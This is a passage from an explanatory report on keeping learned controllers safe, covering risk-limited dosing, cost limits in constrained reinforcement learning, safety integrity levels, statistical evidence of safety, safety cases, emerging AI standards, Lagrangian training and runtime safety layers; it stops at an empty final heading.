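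Hard constraints work best on quantities the controller sets directly. Software in an insulin pump can cap the dose delivered each hour, but it can't guarantee that glucose will never fall below 54 mg/dL, because glucose also depends on meals, exercise and the patient's body. The same pump might therefore have a hard constraint on the hourly dose, a chance constraint on severe low glucose and a limit on the expected time spent slightly low.

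### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

An average can also hide the danger of a single decision. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, model a controller that reads a patient's test results and chooses one dose. A higher dose brings more benefit and more toxicity, and makes both less predictable. They therefore limit the *realised* cost, which is the toxicity the patient actually suffers, and not the average for similar patients:

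P(C_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

C_t is the toxicity of treatment number t, and τ is the toxicity limit. This is a chance constraint on each decision. A dose is sure to meet it if

g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where g is the strength of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the toxicity expected at full strength, and κ describes how widely toxicity varies around m.

Suppose m is 1, κ is 0.5 and τ is 1. A limit on expected toxicity would allow the full dose, and if toxicity varied symmetrically around its average, half of such patients would exceed the limit. The formula allows a strength of about 0.40 with δ at 1%, and 0.32 with δ at 1 in 10,000. Most of the reduction comes from no longer relying on the average, and making the constraint 100 times stricter lowers the allowed dose by only another fifth. This further reduction is small because the model assumes that extreme outcomes are at least as rare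 as under a bell curve. If toxicity were heavy-tailed, a stricter constraint would lower the dose much more.

In simulations of 10,000 treatments, with toxicity limits from 0.1 to 1, Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of cases. An algorithm that limited only expected toxicity exceeded it in 13% to 24%. They concede that the comparison isn't quite fair, since the second algorithm was designed for a weaker goal. A larger gap in the evidence is that they measured lost benefit against the best policy under the same strict constraint, so we can't tell from their results how much benefit patients lose because of the strictness itself. They also had no suitable patient records, so their realistic test used data on lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the toxicity.

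### How discounting hides late harm

The expected cost J_c(π) discounts future harm in the same way as future reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, harm 500 steps ahead has about 0.7% of the weight of immediate harm (0.99^500). For an insulin controller that acts every five minutes, 500 steps is less than 42 hours. For a controller that acts every second, it is just over eight minutes. Few medical or structural harms develop that quickly. High glucose damages the body over years, and a growing crack in a pressure vessel may also take years to cause damage.

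This weighting can make a limit far too lenient. With a cost of 1 for each step below 54 mg/dL and d = 1, the insulin constraint seemed to cap time at dangerous levels at 1%. But a policy could keep a patient safe for 39 hours, then leave her below 54 mg/dL permanently, and still meet the limit, because all the steps after the 39th hour have a combined weight of less than 1. The weighting is just as lenient on any harm that builds up slowly.

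An equation from Wachi and colleagues shows why. Each time a policy completes a step without causing harm, its remaining allowance, valued at the current step, grows by a factor of 1/γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an allowance unused for 500 steps becomes 152 times as large.

One remedy is to give the cost its own discount factor, which their formulation permits. In a task with a fixed end, the factor can be 1, as it is when Chen and colleagues add up safety over an episode. In treatment without a fixed end, it has to be very close to 1. A controller with five-minute steps needs a factor of about 0.9999934 for harm a year away to keep half its weight, and learning over so long a horizon is difficult. It is often easier to record the cost when the damage begins, for instance by counting each hour of high glucose as it occurs rather than waiting for the kidney disease it may cause.

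Some discounting of future harm is defensible where doctors or engineers will have time to prevent it, but the discount factor should then reflect their chance of doing so. Designers usually choose 0.99 instead, to help the algorithm learn from rewards.

### Should the limit ever be above zero?

Kanwar and colleagues object to positive cost limits in safety-critical work, where, they write, "there is no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of potentially catastrophic failure". They also argue that setting a positive limit blurs the line between the problem and the method. The level that helps training varies with the task, the algorithm and the neural network, so researchers end up tuning the limit like any other training setting.

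Their experiments give this some support. They first trained rival algorithms with a limit of zero, then raised it to 15. On the easier tasks, the policies used the larger allowance and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly declined.

However, a limit of zero may be impossible to meet. The policies that Kanwar and colleagues trained with their own algorithm avoided all violations in 98% to 100% of episodes on three easier tasks, but only 66% to 79% on four harder ones. None of the ten rival algorithms exceeded 93% on any of those four, and the one that reached 93% earned a negative reward. Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest achievable cost may be positive, and recommend further safeguards when the policy is in use. Chen and colleagues call safety in every possible episode an ambitious goal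 and settle for a high probability of safety. Wang and colleagues likewise offer no absolute guarantee in a noisy, unknown environment. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model, if the toxicity limit were zero, the only dose sure to meet it for a patient with positive expected toxicity would be no drug at all.

When zero is out of reach, the target means getting as close as possible, and somebody must still decide how much performance to give up. In Kanwar and colleagues' algorithm, this is set by the *safety bias*, the share of the greatest available cost reduction that each training step must aim for. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 gave more violation-free episodes and less reward, in an almost linear trade-off. They dislike the cost limit because choosing it is arbitrary, but choosing the safety bias is arbitrary too, and a doctor or regulator would find the safety bias much harder to judge.

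Regulators accept small nonzero risks, such as those in HSE's broadly acceptable region, and the diabetes guideline allows some time below 54 mg/dL. But this doesn't justify the limits common in research. A common limit in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, is 25, which permits a collision on one step in 40 in a navigation episode of 1,000 steps. Kanwar and colleagues are right to reject such numbers as safety standards, but their argument doesn't apply to a small limit derived from a tolerable risk.

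### One limit for every task

The usual benchmark limits also differ from task to task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* used a limit of 5 for each of three robots that had to run without exceeding a set speed, and limits of 20, 35 and 40 for three increasingly difficult navigation tasks. The table compares these with a single limit of 20, for the algorithm with access to the true costs.

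| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Return at 20 | Actual cost at usual limit | Actual cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 5.0 | 19.7 |
| Goal (navigation) | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Push (navigation) | 35 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 36.2 | 19.8 |
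| Button (navigation) | 40 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 38.3 | 18.5 |

On the two hardest tasks, this algorithm still kept some of its usual return, 38% on Push and 29% on Button. On the running tasks, the looser limit roughly quadrupled the cost and raised the return by 7% at most. An inspector applying the ALARP principle would question accepting four times the harm for such a small gain.

These results show that the usual limits depend on how hard a task is, not on how much harm a violation does. Button has the highest limit because its moving obstacles are hard to avoid. The same rule in a hospital would let a delivery robot hit more people in a crowded ward than in an empty corridor, even though a collision hurts just as much when it is hard to avoid. If a controller can't do a useful job within the limit that the harm justifies, the designer should improve it or keep it out of the ward.

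The same numerical limit shouldn't be used for every task, because it can allow different amounts of harm. A limit of 20 allows a running robot 20 time steps above the speed limit, but it allows a navigating robot 20 collisions. Comparing how strict the limits are for a glucose controller and a power grid likewise requires a common unit of harm, such as the risk of death per year.

Most research assumes that the designer knows the limit in advance. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, point out that designers often don't know it for a new drug or an unfamiliar road, and propose an algorithm that estimates it from experience. In their model, the controller receives a noisy reading of the limit after each action. A clinical trial can provide similar readings of a biological threshold, such as the dose at which a drug starts to damage the liver, but it can't determine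 how many patients' livers the treatment should be allowed to damage, which is a judgement about tolerable risk.

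## How does a tolerable risk become a numerical limit, and how is it shown to be met?

Engineers had a method for turning a tolerable risk into a requirement on a machine long before learned controllers existed. The method is part of *functional safety*, the discipline concerned with electronic systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, repeats the discipline's definition of safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Under that definition, someone must decide what risk is tolerable before a controller can be called safe.

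### From a hazard to a target

The process starts with a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017) uses the example of a car whose headlights fail. The failure hardly matters at noon, so engineers ask how often people drive in the dark on roads without street lights (the *exposure*), whether a driver who lost her lights there could still stop somewhere safe (the *controllability*), and how bad the injuries would be if she couldn't (the *severity*).

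They then decide how often the failure may happen. For electronic systems on railways, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets the limits. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous running. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, 100 times higher. The company chooses between the two limits according to the failure's most credible unsafe outcome. It may use a higher limit if a safeguard outside the system makes up the difference. The limits apply only if the risk has not already been shown to be acceptable through a code of practice or a comparison with an existing system.

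A target for a whole machine also has to cover everything that can go wrong with it. The UK government's *Regulatory Article 1230*, a rule for military aircraft, describes how aviation engineers deal with this. Past accidents suggested that technical faults caused about one crash per ten million flying hours, and a large airliner has roughly 100 failure conditions that could cause a crash. Dividing that rate equally among the conditions gives each one the well-known limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

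### Integrity levels

Engineers usually convert the raw frequency into an integrity level, a grade that suppliers use to determine how much reliability and care a part needs. IEC 61508, the general standard from which several sectors derived their own, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, such as steering, the SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. For one that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency stop, it limits the chance of failure when the function is needed.

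| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) | Chance of failure when needed (occasional use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

*Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels* (Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues, 2012) explains that the grade applies differently to two kinds of fault. Engineers address random hardware faults, such as a chip wearing out, by selecting good components, duplicating them and calculating the probability that they fail. For design faults, which include every software bug, the grade sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the product. A SIL 4 label on software therefore describes how rigorously it was developed and checked, and does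 not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, bases its grades on three ratings instead of starting from a frequency. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (three classes), exposure (four) and controllability (three). Only a hazard in the worst class on all three scales gets ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level. Each step down on any scale lowers the grade by one, to C, B, A and then ordinary quality management.

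For the failed headlights, an engineer might choose severity 3 because the crash could kill, exposure 3 because the situation takes up between 1% and 10% of driving time, and controllability 2 because they judge that at least 90% of drivers would cope. Those ratings give ASIL B, two steps below the top grade. If a learned controller replaced the driver and couldn't stop safely without lights, controllability would move to the worst class, and the same headlights would have to meet the stricter ASIL C because no driver could step in.

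### Why equal grades do not mean equal safety

Blanquart and colleagues find that aviation, space, railways, cars, nuclear power and industrial automation all set a maximum tolerable probability for each severity of harm. Grading by severity is therefore much the same as grading by frequency, provided each sector has defined the boundary of acceptable risk. But the sectors draw that boundary in different places and assign the grade to different things. The table draws mainly on Quéré and Baufreton, who worked with colleagues from several of these industries to compare the standards.

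| Sector | What mainly fixes the grade | What engineers grade | Can redundancy lower a part's grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Severity of the worst failure | Functions, then the items that perform them | Yes, at system level |
| Road vehicles | Severity, exposure and controllability | Individual safety requirements | Yes, at any level |
| Railways | Frequency of the hazard | Functions, then systems | The standards give no guidance |
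| Space | Severity of the worst consequence | Functions, then products | The standards give no guidance |
| Nuclear power | Accident conditions for the type of reactor | Functions, then systems | The standards do not consider it |

A car part with a middling safety grade may be one of two that back each other up, while a power station part with a similarly named grade may meet it on its own. Sectors also differ in how they reach safety after a fault, since a train can usually stop when it detects one but an aircraft has to keep flying.

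Even comparing ASILs with SILs by their numbers gives conflicting answers. ISO 26262 sets a target hardware failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, which would match SIL 4, but the share of its own faults that the system must detect is closer to the SIL 3 requirement. ASIL B and ASIL C have the same target rate, 10⁻⁷ per hour, and differ in other requirements.

Software is even harder to compare. For software of the top grade, the railway standards highly recommend formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, but the aviation standard doesn't recommend them for any grade. Quéré and Baufreton ask whether the top software grades of six sectors could count as equivalent. They think the question can be answered qualitatively for automation, cars, nuclear power and railways, but leave open whether it can be answered numerically. To find out whether a hospital robot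 faces a stricter limit than a car, one has to compare the risks of death behind the grades.

### A worked conversion

Suppose a learned policy steers a heavy floor-cleaning machine in a railway station. The person most exposed to it is a kiosk worker who spends 2,000 hours a year on the concourse. The designers cap her risk of death from all the station's hazards at 1 in 10,000 per year, HSE's limit for members of the public, and allot a tenth of that, 1 in 100,000, to the controller. They count a *violation* whenever the machine gets too close to her to stop in time, and estimate that one violation in 100 would kill her.

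| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk of death per hour | 1/10,000 ÷ 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The controller's share | × 1/10 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Violations allowed per hour | ÷ 1/100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Violations allowed per decision, at ten decisions a second | ÷ 36,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The machine may endanger any one person at most once in two million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 2 of IEC 61508. If every such event were fatal, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which falls within SIL 4.

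The estimated share of violations that are fatal therefore changes the grade by two levels, and it is also the figure that designers can change most easily. In ISO/IEC's order of preference for reducing risk, safer design comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, then information for users. Making a machine lighter and slower counts as safer design. If a speed cap meant that only one violation in 1,000 was fatal, the policy could commit ten times as many violations for the same risk of death. The calculation therefore determines what the controller may do, such as how fast it may drive near people, as well as the cost limit.

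The calculation is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the share of a tenth is a convention and the 1 in 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Under the railway regulation, minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements, and this example would probably not meet that condition. The calculation also starts from a ceiling, the most risk that HSE tolerates. A designer who aimed instead for HSE's broadly acceptable region, at 1 in a million, would have to make every result in the table 100 times smaller.

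In a constrained Markov decision process with undiscounted episodes of 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds, this result limits expected violations to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per episode, or one in 72 million episodes. If the cost counts unsafe steps instead, and a violation typically lasts five seconds, the limit is 50 times as high, about 7 × 10⁻⁷. The limit of 25 commonly used in Safety Gymnasium research is about 36 million times this unsafe-step limit.

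The gap affects how to read research results. A policy that completed 99% of such episodes without a violation would look excellent in a research paper, but it would endanger someone in the station about every three hours.

### The rule of three

Setting a limit of one violation in two million hours is easier than showing that a machine meets it. Suppose violations happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no violations in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n hours would have less than a 5% chance of producing no violations. Engineers who see none in that time can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

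For the cleaning machine, the rule requires six million hours without a violation, which 1,000 machines running day and night near people would complete in about eight months. Counting deaths instead would require 600 million hours, which would take the same machines 68 years. Counting violations makes the test 100 times shorter only because the designers have assumed that one violation in 100 is fatal, which the test does not check. Meeting the railway target of 10⁻⁹ an hour would require three billion hours, or about 340 years with the same 1,000 machines.

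Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. (At the 2024 American rate of 1.2 deaths, the requirement drops slightly, to 250 million miles.)

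The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a fleet could easily fail the test without being dangerous. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The chance would be 22% at half the human death rate and about 75% at a tenth of it. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

The required level of confidence also affects how strict a standard is, though less visibly than the limit itself. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough. A regulator who sets a demanding rate but accepts weak confidence may be less strict overall than one who sets a looser rate but requires 99% confidence.

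Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. If its cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 test cars. Safer cars would need even longer because there would be fewer deaths to count.

### What trials can show, and what they can't

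Harms that happen often are much easier to test. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, and even measuring the rate to within 20% takes only about 125 million. Low glucose is even more common. A patient at the guideline limit spends 14 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL, and a trial with a few dozen patients can measure that in weeks. The same trial would provide almost no evidence about a fatal overdose that affects one user in 100,000 a year.

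Engineers can split the rate of a rare harm into parts that they can test. Suppose a child runs in front of the cleaning machine once in 10,000 hours. Observing enough of these events in the station would take centuries, but a simulator can stage 10,000 of them in an afternoon. If the machine stops every time, the rule of three puts its chance of failing to stop at no more than 3 in 10,000. Multiplying this by the rate at which children run in front of the machine gives an accident rate of no more than 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. This method depends on the simulated children moving like real ones, on the once in 10,000 hours being right, and on engineers having thought to include children among the hazards.

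A separate protective device allows a similar split. If the policy makes a dangerous move once in 10,000 hours and an emergency stop misses one in 1,000 of those moves, a dangerous move goes unstopped once in ten million hours. Engineers can test the stop on its own with about 3,000 staged dangerous situations. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, and they are not if the policy and the stop rely on the same camera, since a dirty lens can disable both.

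The remaining uncertainty can be resolved only in service. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a committee of the US Congress that there was no proven, practical way to establish a driverless car's safety before widespread use. Kalra proposed a lower safety threshold for early projects in controlled surroundings and a higher one for general sale. The number of exemptions from vehicle safety standards could likewise start small and increase once the cars had proved safe. At the time, the law capped these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year, and developers wanted up to 100,000.

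At 12,000 miles per vehicle a year, a fleet of 2,500 would take nine years to cover 275 million miles, while a fleet of 100,000 would take less than three months. In either case, cars no safer than human drivers would kill about three people over that distance. But a company with the small fleet can stop after the first death, or after a run of near misses, before many more cars are on the road. Commercial robotaxis have since driven far more miles than the old tests covered, with the public already exposed to them.

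Kalra accepts that early use puts other people at risk, and compares it to letting teenagers drive so that they can learn. The comparison supports close supervision at least as strongly as early release, because a learner's permit comes with restrictions. Evidence from service is also evidence about the version that produced it, so a company that retrains its policy every month can't simply add up a year's miles and treat the total as a test of the latest version.

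### Does a learned policy have a failure rate?

Many safety engineers object that failure rates suit parts that wear out, not software. One relay fails unpredictably, but a thousand relays fail at a steady rate. A frozen policy normally responds the same way to the same input. If it mistakes a wheelchair for a luggage trolley, it will do so again tomorrow and in every other station that uses it. The railway regulation's term for this is a *systematic failure*, one that happens repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs or conditions.

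A violation rate is still meaningful for such a policy, but it describes the policy and its surroundings together. The machine's rate depends on how often wheelchair users cross the concourse, so if a clinic opens next door and more of them pass through, the rate rises even if the software is unchanged. A limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ violations an hour is therefore meaningful only for a stated operating domain, that is, the conditions in which the controller is permitted to work.

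The objection is more serious for two common calculations. If two independent chips each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, both should fail together in about 1 in 100 million cases. Using two copies of the same policy doesn't bring this gain, because both will misread the same wheelchair. The rule of three has a similar problem because it assumes that hours are independent. A million hours in one quiet station are much weaker evidence than a million spread over 500 stations, and no formula gives the exact difference.

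To deal with systematic faults, the regulation requires the company to show that the system meets the numerical target and to control design faults through safety and quality processes that match the target's strictness. Long experience supports relying on these processes for ordinary software, but the basis for relying on them is much weaker for learned software. ISO/IEC points out that developers of learned functions work less from a specification and more from data, so there may be no document that states what the policy should do in each case.

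Some of the usual checks also mean little for neural networks. Every sector that Quéré and Baufreton compared measures *structural coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests have exercised, and requires more of it at higher grades. In a program full of "if" statements, coverage shows which branches the tests missed. A neural network does nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can exercise almost all its code and reveal next to nothing.

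Engineers should keep the numerical limit for learned policies, because without it nobody could say how much testing is enough or when results in service should cause alarm. But they can't infer the number from a grade, as they are used to doing with conventional software.

### What a safety case has to contain

Because no single test is sufficient, regulators in several sectors ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It traditionally combines evidence about the product, such as test results, with evidence about the process, such as records of reviews. For a learned policy, the process evidence is less informative, so the safety case relies more on evidence about the product.

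The safety case for the cleaning machine would open with a specific, testable claim that this version of the policy will commit no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ violations an hour in stations of this layout with crowds up to this density. It would then give the hazards and the arithmetic behind the limit, with a source for every assumption, including the 1 in 100. The European Commission also requires railway companies to record the conditions on which safe use depends and pass them to whoever has to show that the system fits safely into the railway. For example, the station manager would have to be told if the machine is safe only on dry floors.

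The case must also show that the training and test data cover the situations that matter. ISO/IEC warns that each new batch of common observations can steer a model away from rarer but real behaviour. The developers would need to count the wheelchairs, crutches and running children in the data, and test on them separately. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must lower net harm and also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving in ways that would count as negligent in a human driver.

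The company then describes the protective devices, gives evidence that they don't share the policy's weaknesses, and sets out a plan for the machine's working life. The plan covers what the company will record, how many near misses will lead it to take the machine out of service, and what it must repeat after retraining. ISO/IEC warns that continued learning undermines the evidence from testing, so a company may prefer to freeze the policy and treat each update as a new product with its own safety case.

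A safety case is only as reliable as the search for evidence against it. The company that hopes to sell the machine usually writes the case, and people who set out to show that something is safe tend to conclude that it is. An independent assessor should therefore see the failed tests and discarded versions as well as the final results.

### What the standards now say

The main safety standards have not yet settled how to treat any of this. ISO/IEC wrote in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbade it. Its own report describes methods and risks but imposes no requirements. The report considers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The cleaning machine with a simple emergency stop is an example of the second case, which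 is by far the easiest to justify because existing standards already cover the stop.

For AI inside the safety function itself, the report sorts technologies into three classes. Class I technology can fully meet existing standards. Class II can't, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. For class III, no such methods are known. A small model that follows well-understood physics might reach class I, but this will be hard for a large neural network trained by trial and error, since ISO/IEC says compatibility is difficult to show where the model is neither transparent nor complete.

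The successor is a specification in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and experts were still commenting on a draft of its worked examples in April 2026. It matters more than its predecessor because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on it. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, applies IEC 61508 directly to class I software, but to class II software only together with the extra requirements of TS 22440. IEC scheduled the final vote on one part of the new edition to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027. Until then, a company that wants to use a learned policy in a safety function has to work from the 2010 edition, which predates modern deep learning, and persuade an assessor case by case.

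## What keeps a learned policy within its limit?

Designers have to build a limit into the policy's training, the set of actions it can choose, or a safety layer that checks each action while the machine runs, because writing the limit into a safety case does not change what the machine does. Many designs combine these methods, which offer very different assurances.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

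With the *Lagrangian method*, designers no longer have to guess a penalty weight, because the training algorithm finds one. In place of the constrained problem, the algorithm maximises

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the policy's average cost and updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + K(J_c(π) − d))

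K is a small positive number that sets how fast the penalty changes. Suppose d is 25, K is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. If the average cost is 45, λ rises to 0.7 and the penalty for harm increases. If the average cost is 15, λ falls to 0.4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

The multiplier settles when the average cost equals d, or at zero if the policy stays below d without a penalty. The update depends only on the average cost, not on how the cost is spread across episodes. On a simulated car-navigation task, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of about 17 for a common Lagrangian method, but a cost of 64 or more in 1% of episodes. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), Zhou, Booher and colleagues try to prevent such episodes by giving the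 reward less weight wherever a learned estimate of danger is high. This cut collisions by 33% on a task with moving obstacles, with little loss of reward.

Even the average cost is hard to hold steady. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that the update to λ adds up past errors. While the cost is above the limit d, λ keeps rising, so the penalty is highest just as the cost gets back down to d. The penalty then pushes the cost well below d, λ falls, and the policy returns to risky behaviour. A larger K dampens these swings but eventually lowers the return. Stooke and colleagues instead added terms to the update that respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising, as many industrial controllers do.

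The swings are still a problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often policies exceeded the limit during training on two simulated vehicle tasks. Policies exceeded it 68% and 81% of the time with the standard method, and 62% and 72% with the version from Stooke and colleagues. A new update, which estimates and cancels disturbances, reduced this to 42% and 47%. Giving each state its own multiplier could make the penalty more precise, but according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it makes the swings worse unless the designer adds a further correction.

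A more serious weakness than these swings is that the multiplier shapes the network only during training. Once the policy is frozen and in use, the multiplier can't rise again when conditions change, as they did when Kwon and colleagues tried their policies on new patients.

### Restricting the actions

A fixed bound is the simplest restriction. If software caps a valve at 60% open, the valve can't open further whatever the network outputs, even in conditions outside its training. Software can also limit the rate of change. A valve that can move by only two percentage points a second can't slam shut and send a pressure surge down the pipe. But in an emergency the valve may need to shut quickly, so the designer has to know which direction is safe.

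A bound on each action doesn't limit their combined effect. Several insulin doses that are each within the bound can together cause dangerously low glucose, a problem known as *insulin stacking*, so the designer also has to limit the running total.

Another approach is to work out the permitted actions from a model before training starts. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that has to cross a room while a janitor moves around at random. The robot can find the most efficient route only by trying different floor surfaces, so the designers must remove unsafe moves first. Permitted moves can also conflict. In one small example, the probability of reaching a bad state had to stay below 30%, but two risky choices that were each acceptable alone raised it to 36% together. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially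 with the number of states.

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") goes further and builds the constraint into the definition of an action. It treats the constraint as a surface and lets the policy choose only movements along it. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), ATACOM's developers give the example of a point on a sphere, which stays on the sphere if it moves only along the surface.

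A rule such as "don't touch the wall" must first be turned into a surface by adding a variable. In a simplified version, suppose a robot's hand is x metres from the wall, and write x = s². The policy chooses how fast s changes, up to 0.5 per second. Because x changes at 2s times that rate, the hand can approach the wall at no more than s metres per second. This limit is 1 m/s at one metre, 0.1 m/s at one centimetre and zero at the wall, so the hand cannot pass through the wall even if an untrained network chooses at random.

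This holds exactly only if the controller acts continuously. If it acts 20 times a second and the hand is 0.1 mm from the wall, the hand could be allowed to approach at 1 cm/s and move 0.4 mm too far before the next decision. ATACOM therefore adds a correction that pulls the robot back towards the surface. Its developers say they can make violations as small as they like, but not zero. They first tested the method on simulated air hockey. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) extended it to a real air-hockey robot and showed mathematically that violations stay bounded under disturbances.

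ATACOM needs each constraint to be a smooth formula. Like other hard-constraint methods, it works best on quantities that the controller sets directly, such as a robot's joint positions. Safety at each step also doesn't guarantee safety later. Robohub gives the example of an animal that dodges its predators at every moment while the pack gradually surrounds it.

### Checking each action before it happens

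A safety layer checks the policy's action and carries it out if it passes. Otherwise, the layer carries out an action from a trusted fallback controller. For example, suppose the station cleaning machine is heading straight for a suitcase on the floor. The policy chooses an acceleration, a, ten times a second. The brakes can slow the machine by at least 1 m/s², and the designers want to keep a margin of 0.2 m.

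For each proposal, the layer calculates how much room the machine would need if it followed the proposal for 0.1 seconds and then braked fully. At speed v, this is

0.1v + 0.005a + (v + 0.1a)²/2 + 0.2

The first two terms are the distance covered in the next 0.1 seconds, the third is the stopping distance from the new speed, and the last is the margin. Suppose the policy twice proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².

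| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the suitcase | 1.000 m | 0.895 m |
| Current speed | 1.0 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| Distance covered in the next 0.1 s | 0.105 m | 0.115 m |
| Stopping distance after that | 0.605 m | 0.720 m |
| Room needed, with margin | 0.910 m | 1.035 m |
| Result | Allow | Override |

At the second decision, the layer rejects the proposal and brakes fully, which stops the machine 0.29 m from the suitcase. A less abrupt layer would choose the permitted action closest to the proposal, which here means braking gently at about 0.18 m/s².

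The layer approved the first action only because the machine could still stop afterwards, so the machine still has room to stop when the layer rejects the second. The same reasoning applies at every step, so no series of approved actions can lead to a position from which the machine can't stop in time. A layer that checked only for a collision in the next 0.1 seconds would have approved both proposals and kept approving similar ones until it was too late to brake.

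### A simple layer can carry the integrity claim

The check is one line of arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the policy chose its action. If the layer has its own distance sensor and the final say over the brakes, engineers can write the safety case on the assumption that the policy always proposes the worst possible action. The machine's SIL 2 requirement then applies to the sensor, the check and the brakes, which existing standards already cover, rather than to the neural network. The company can retrain the policy without redoing the collision part of the safety case.

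This layer is the most important design choice for regulation because it moves the burden of proof to components that an assessor can examine, without loosening the limit.

The advantage shrinks if the layer relies on a neural network. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared two layers on a simulated car. One used a neural network to estimate whether the car was in a safe state, which reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely, much like the braking check. No violations occurred with this second layer in five training runs on each of two tasks. However, it only had to forecast the movements of a simulated car, which is far easier than forecasting those of a real one.

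Oh and colleagues also proved that a policy trained behind a perfect safety layer can, in the long run, perform as well as the best policy that never breaks the constraint. A perfect layer blocks only those actions after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. Real layers have to be more cautious because they can't identify those actions exactly.

### When a safety layer fails

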